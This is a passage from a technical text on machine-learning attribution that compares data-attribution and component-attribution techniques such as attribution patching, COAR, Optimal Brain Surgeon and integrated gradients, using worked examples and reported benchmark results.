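The runs that continue from the trained weights need a control with nothing deleted, for the reason given earlier. Training the linearized model takes extra work, but a few subsets may be enough to tell these cases apart. If the error comes only from differences between seeds, averaging over several networks may help. If the outputs aren't linear in the weights, averaging won't remove the error, and differentiating through training is a better way to correct the data scores.

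## Which techniques can be moved between data and component attribution

Differentiating through training can correct data scores but not ablation scores, because ablation involves no training. Other techniques are easier to move between data and component attribution, and Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should move them far more often.

### The argument for a unified view

Their main evidence is a table that sorts attribution methods by technique. It also has a column for input features. The columns for data and components, slightly shortened, look like this:

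| Technique | Data | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Direct perturbation | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley values | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Learned masks | – | Subnetwork pruning |
| First derivatives | Gradient inner products | Attribution patching |
| Second derivatives | Influence functions | – |
| Paths | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Linear fits | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

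Zhang and colleagues treat the empty cells as research opportunities. For instance, they suggest trying Hessians for component attribution, since influence functions already use them for data attribution.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that the two fields have done well separately and that each should be compared with its own neighbors, such as methods that select small training sets for data attribution and pruning for component attribution. Another is that the categories leave out some methods, such as sparse autoencoders. A third, from Saphra and Wiegreffe, is that different research communities mean different things by attribution. Zhang and colleagues see this third view as compatible with their position, since communities can share techniques without sharing definitions.

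Zhang and colleagues give the third objection too little weight. Two methods in the same row of the table can estimate the effects of quite different changes, and they acknowledge that the fields compute gradients for different purposes. Sharing a technique is also a weaker connection than sharing a kernel. In the contribution table, data scores and parameter scores are sums of the same numbers, but most component methods have no such link to the training data.

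### Attribution patching

Causal tracing, also called activation patching, needs a separate run of the model for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates the results of all those runs from gradients. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output $f$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, its score is

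$$\hat\Delta_c=\big(a_c^{\text{clean}}-a_c^{\text{corrupted}}\big)^\top\nabla_{a_c}f,$$

with the gradient taken on the corrupted prompt. This estimates how much $f$ would rise if we copied the component's clean activation into the corrupted run.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all components. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates to test. It reportedly works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2=0.27$) between the estimated and real effects of patching connections between components. The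 estimates were typically about twice the real effects.

This score is not a gradient inner product in the sense of the tangent kernel. Suppose a layer computes $z=Wh$ from its input $h$, and let $\delta=\partial f/\partial z$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta h^\top$, so for two inputs the layer's gradient inner product is

$$(\delta^\top\delta')\,(h^\top h').$$

For a linear layer, the gradient inner product used in data attribution compares the training and test examples' activations with each other and their gradients with each other. Attribution patching instead multiplies a difference between activations by a single gradient, and its formula does not use a training example.

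Patching and parameter scoring overlap in one case, when we patch $z$ with zero. The predicted fall in output is then $\delta^\top z=\delta^\top Wh$, which is exactly the sum of the parameter scores $\theta_k\,\partial_k f$ for the weights in $W$. At a stationary point with weight decay, this sum is a column total of the contribution table, and so a sum of gradient products over the whole training set. The equality does not hold when the new activation comes from another prompt.

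### COAR and regression on random subsets

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR sets a random 5% or 10% of a network's components to zero, records the output for one input, and repeats this many times with different components. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the set of components left intact, and uses the coefficients as component scores. COAR uses no gradients, so its scores aren't gradient inner products.

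For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Shah and colleagues used 22,720 convolutional filters as the components and fit the regression on 100,000 random ablations. When they ablated new random sets of 5% of the filters, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. The best alternative, which measures the effect of ablating each filter by itself, had a correlation of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10% of the components, the same fraction as in the regression, and 0.68 when they ablated 15%.

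The scores were also useful for editing models. Ablating eight filters lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. Another network had learned to associate a blue square with airplanes, and adding the square to test images cut its accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters raised it back to 84%. In a face-classification task, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell by 5%.

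COAR is essentially the datamodel method applied to components. This transfer is sound because the regression needs only a list of what was left out and the resulting output, so it works equally well for retraining and ablation. It takes far less computation for components, because each measurement is a forward pass instead of a training run. But the two kinds of score have different meanings. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation doesn't truly remove a component, since it pushes later activations into an unusual range.

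Regression can also detect components that can substitute for each other. For the earlier output $\min(1,\theta_1+\theta_2)$ at weights $(2,3)$, gradients and single ablations score both weights 0. If we ablate each weight independently with probability $p$, the average output is 1 when weight 1 is present and $1-p$ when it is absent, so its regression score is $p$. This score is 0.5 if we ablate half the components on average, but only 0.05 if we ablate 5%. The fraction ablated should therefore be close to the fraction the user plans to remove.

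*ProxySPEX* (2025) replaces the linear fit with decision trees, which can represent interactions, and applies the same algorithm to both data and component attribution. For data, it used image classifiers retrained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found groups of similar training images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For components, it switched off attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice history questions. Keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave a more accurate pruned model than keeping those selected with a linear fit.

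### Random projection must keep the components separate

Random projection approximately preserves inner products, which are sums over parameters, but it does not preserve each parameter's term in the sum. For example, a projection that adds the derivatives of two weights maps the gradients $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ to the same number, so we can no longer tell which weight had the nonzero derivative.

LoGRA's layer-by-layer projection, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), avoids this at the level of layers, and *GraSS* (2025) works the same way. LoRIF, the method in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), uses LoGRA's projection to reduce each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix, then compresses those 1,024 numbers to 64. Scoring the heads or neurons within a layer separately would require a separate projection for each. If a layer has 32 heads and each head gets as many coordinates as the whole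 layer did, this takes 32 times as much storage.

For component scores that don't involve training examples, projection has little use, because there are no thousands of stored gradients to compress.

### An inverse Hessian estimates refitting

The empty cell for second derivatives of components is not as empty as it looks, because pruning research filled it in the early 1990s. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, which removes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. Near a minimum, a small change $\delta\theta$ in the weights raises the training loss by about $\frac12\delta\theta^\top H\,\delta\theta$. Minimizing this under the condition that weight $q$ becomes zero gives

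$$\delta\theta=-\frac{\theta_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,$$

where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss rises by $\theta_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$. For $H$, Hassibi and Stork use the Gauss-Newton matrix, as influence functions do.

In the ridge example, the weights are $(0.8,0.6)$ and the prediction at $(1,2)$ is 2.0. Zeroing the second weight leaves $(0.8,0)$ and a prediction of 0.8. Refitting without it gives $(1,0)$ and a prediction of 1.0. With the inverse matrix from the TRAK calculation, the correction is

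$$\delta\theta=-\frac{0.6}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix}-0.2\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which changes the weights to exactly $(1,0)$. The same calculation works for the first weight:

| Weight removed | Fall after zeroing it | Fall after refitting | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The predicted fall in the output is the expression on the left below. On the right is the earlier formula for deleting training example $i$ from a kernel model, where $M$ is the inverse of the kernel matrix plus its ridge term:

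$$\frac{\theta_q\,[H^{-1}g(x)]_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha_i\,[M\,k(x)]_i}{M_{ii}}.$$

The two formulas have the same form, with weights and parameter curvature in place of coefficients and kernel values. The transfer works here because both formulas estimate the effect of removing something and refitting.

Using $H^{-1}$ in an ablation score is a mistake. If we replace the gradient in $\theta_k\,\partial_kf$ with $H^{-1}g(x)$, the two weights score 0 and 0.6, which match neither the effects of zeroing (0.8 and 1.2) nor those of refitting (0 and 1.0). The scores also depend on the arbitrary scale of the training objective, since multiplying the objective by 10 divides them by 10 without changing the fitted weights.

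For neural networks, Optimal Brain Surgeon is approximate, and it estimates the result of refitting near the current weights, not training from scratch. Hassibi and Stork tested it on small networks for three logic problems. Without retraining, it kept the original accuracy with 14 of 58 weights on the first problem, 15 of 39 on the second and 4 of 39 on the third. Versions for language models usually work on one layer at a time. They minimize the change in the layer's output, so the Hessian is $2X^\top X$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs (*Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*, 2025). The remaining weights then compensate only within that layer, which is a much weaker form of refitting.

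Pruning and data attribution can share curvature in another way. *Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026) prunes a layer by minimizing $\lVert X(\widehat W-W)A^\top\rVert^2$, where $\widehat W$ is the pruned weight matrix and $A$ contains the gradients that reach the layer's output. This penalizes changes that the loss is sensitive to, and it also helps to preserve the per-example gradients. They removed half the weights of Llama-3.2-3B and used the pruned model to select 5% of a fine-tuning dataset. A fresh model trained on this selection scored 49.4% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 49.5% when the full model chose the data. The score was 47.2% with a pruning method that uses only layer outputs.

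That is good evidence that a pruned model can replace the original for selecting data. It is weaker evidence that the pruned model can replace it for estimating individual scores, since only 54% of the selected examples matched the full model's.

### The Hessian that ablation needs

Ablation scores can use second derivatives, but of the output, and without an inverse. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion to attribution patching. For a change $\delta$ in an activation,

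$$f(a+\delta)-f(a)\approx\nabla_af^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation.

The same expansion applies to ablating weights. In the ridge example, the output is linear in the weights, so $H_f=0$ and the ablation scores need no correction, even though the loss has the curvature matrix used above. For $f=\theta_1\theta_2$ at $(2,3)$, the first-order estimate is a fall of 12 when both weights are set to zero. Adding the second-order term, $(-2)(-3)=6$, reduces the estimated fall to 6, which is the correct value.

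A program can compute $H_f\delta$ with one extra backward pass, without forming the matrix. But each component needs its own calculation, so the correction loses much of attribution patching's speed. Local corrections take less computation, but they don't work. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, because most of the relevant curvature comes from later layers.

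The ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate's size can also be used to flag unreliable scores. For Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that inaccurate. Since computing the ratio already requires the second-order term, it is mainly useful for deciding which components need a more accurate method or a real patch.

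### Integrating along a path

A single correction can overshoot if the change is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into steps and recompute both derivatives at each step. *Integrated gradients*, an older method, averages the gradient along the line from one activation to the other. As more points are used, the average gradient times the change approaches the exact effect. ExPLAIND relies on the same fact for each step of training.

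The table shows errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are choosing the right name, as in Nanda's example, and recalling facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
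| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |

One step doubled the error on Pythia, where the activations changed a lot. Five steps did about as well as integrated gradients, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the largest model. On factual recall, every method had a large error. For whole circuits of connections, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also found integrated gradients better than plain attribution patching in seven of eight comparisons.

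Path integration also works well for components, but the researcher has to choose the path, and the intermediate activations along it may never occur in normal use. In data attribution, the training run determines the path, and the network actually had each set of weights along it.

The choice of path doesn't change the total effect, but it does change how that effect is divided among components. For $f=\theta_1\theta_2$ at $(2,3)$, shrinking both weights to zero in proportion gives each a share of 3. Zeroing weight 1 first gives it all 6 and leaves nothing for weight 2. Neither split matches the separate ablation effects, which are 6 for each weight. Integrating over one component alone, with the others held fixed, gives the effect of switching it off.

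### Averaging over networks trained with different seeds

TRAK becomes much more accurate when it averages over several networks, which works because a training example is the same in every network. The same averaging can be misleading for components, because a neuron or head has no fixed identity across training runs. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. If one network uses its first head for a task and another uses its second, with scores of $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, the average is $(2.5,2.5)$, which describes neither network.

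Few components have clear counterparts across training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% consistently responded to the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reported that nearly 6% did so late in training.

Attention heads are easier to match, but not in every layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models many times and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in one of the middle layers. Heads were considerably more stable when models were trained with AdamW, which includes weight decay, than with Adam.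 *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every seed, but their positions varied between seeds.

It is therefore better to average scores for whole layers, or for groups of heads with the same function, such as induction heads. Averaging individual heads makes sense only after matching them and checking that the matches are good. Zhang and colleagues describe the repeated noisy runs in causal tracing as a counterpart to TRAK's ensembles, but these runs average out the noise added to one network's inputs and don't show whether another training run would produce the same component.

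### Evaluation on random subsets

The evaluation method behind the linear datamodeling score also works well for components, and Shah and colleagues' test of COAR has the same design. Component results are easier to interpret because there is no variation between training runs. A network with the same weights set to zero gives the same output every time, so any shortfall in the correlation comes from the scores or from interactions that a sum can't represent.

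Component research also has a counterpart to deleting the highest-scoring training examples. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, ranks a network's parts by score, keeps the top ones, and measures how much of the model's behavior remains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores, ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard when it appeared. A learned mask over training examples would fill the other empty cell in the table above, but testing each mask would require retraining the model unless one differentiates through training, as MAGIC does.

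These tests can rank methods differently. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method designed to do well on circuit tests like MIB's. It estimated the effects of single components significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. A method's rank on a benchmark is informative only if the benchmark makes the kind of change the user cares about.

### The same function with different weights

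Data scores and component scores can also depend differently on how a network's weights are scaled. Take $f=\theta_1\theta_2x$. Its gradient is $(\theta_2x,\,\theta_1x)$, so the tangent kernel is $(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)\,xx'$. Two sets of weights give the same function:

| Weights | Output | Score of each weight | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | $6x$ | $6x$ | $13xx'$ |
| (1, 6) | $6x$ | $6x$ | $37xx'$ |

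The parameter scores and the effects of zeroing a weight are the same, but the kernel nearly triples. In a larger network, this can change the ranking of training examples. For example, adding a second input with its own pair of weights, fixed at $(2,3)$, gives $f=\theta_1\theta_2x_1+6x_2$. When the first pair is also $(2,3)$, the training inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$ have kernel values of 13 and 19.5 with the test input $(1,1)$. Changing the first pair to $(1,6)$ leaves the function the same but raises the first value to 37, which reverses the ranking.

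An inverse Gauss-Newton matrix without a ridge term removes this dependence for gradients in the span of the training gradients, because the matrix changes along with the gradients. Adding a ridge term brings back some of the dependence. Weight decay during training also helps because it favors weights of equal magnitude within each pair, which here means $\theta_1=\theta_2=\sqrt6$ (or both negative) and a kernel factor of 12.

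Normalizing gradients is therefore a poor candidate for transfer. It made tangent-kernel surrogates more faithful, but it would make parameter scores depend on the scaling when they didn't before. At $x=1$, a parameter score is 6 for both sets of weights, and dividing it by the length of the gradient gives 1.66 for the first set and 0.99 for the second.

### Conditions for a sound transfer

The most important condition for moving a technique is that both uses concern the same counterfactual. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) observes that papers in its field usually disagree about which counterfactual to study, not about how well a method estimates it. Component attribution must specify whether the component's activation is set to zero or to its value on another prompt, whether the other weights can adjust afterwards, and which output to measure. An inverse Hessian is appropriate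 only if the other weights can adjust.

Gradient-based methods also need the change to be small enough, and their success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in the robot-control model π0.5 and found no significant correlation (0.09).

The parameter coordinates must also keep their meaning. If a technique mixes parameters, compares components from different networks, or depends on how the weights are scaled, its component scores may be meaningless even when its data scores are good.

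Finally, the transferred method needs a direct test on the model it will be used on. For components, this can take very little computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that in GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and that a component's error on some prompts strongly predicted its error on others. Measuring a few components exactly can therefore reveal much of the error and help correct it. No check on data scores takes as little computation, but retraining without the highest-scoring examples, and again without a random set of the same size, at least shows whether the highest-scoring examples matter more than random ones.
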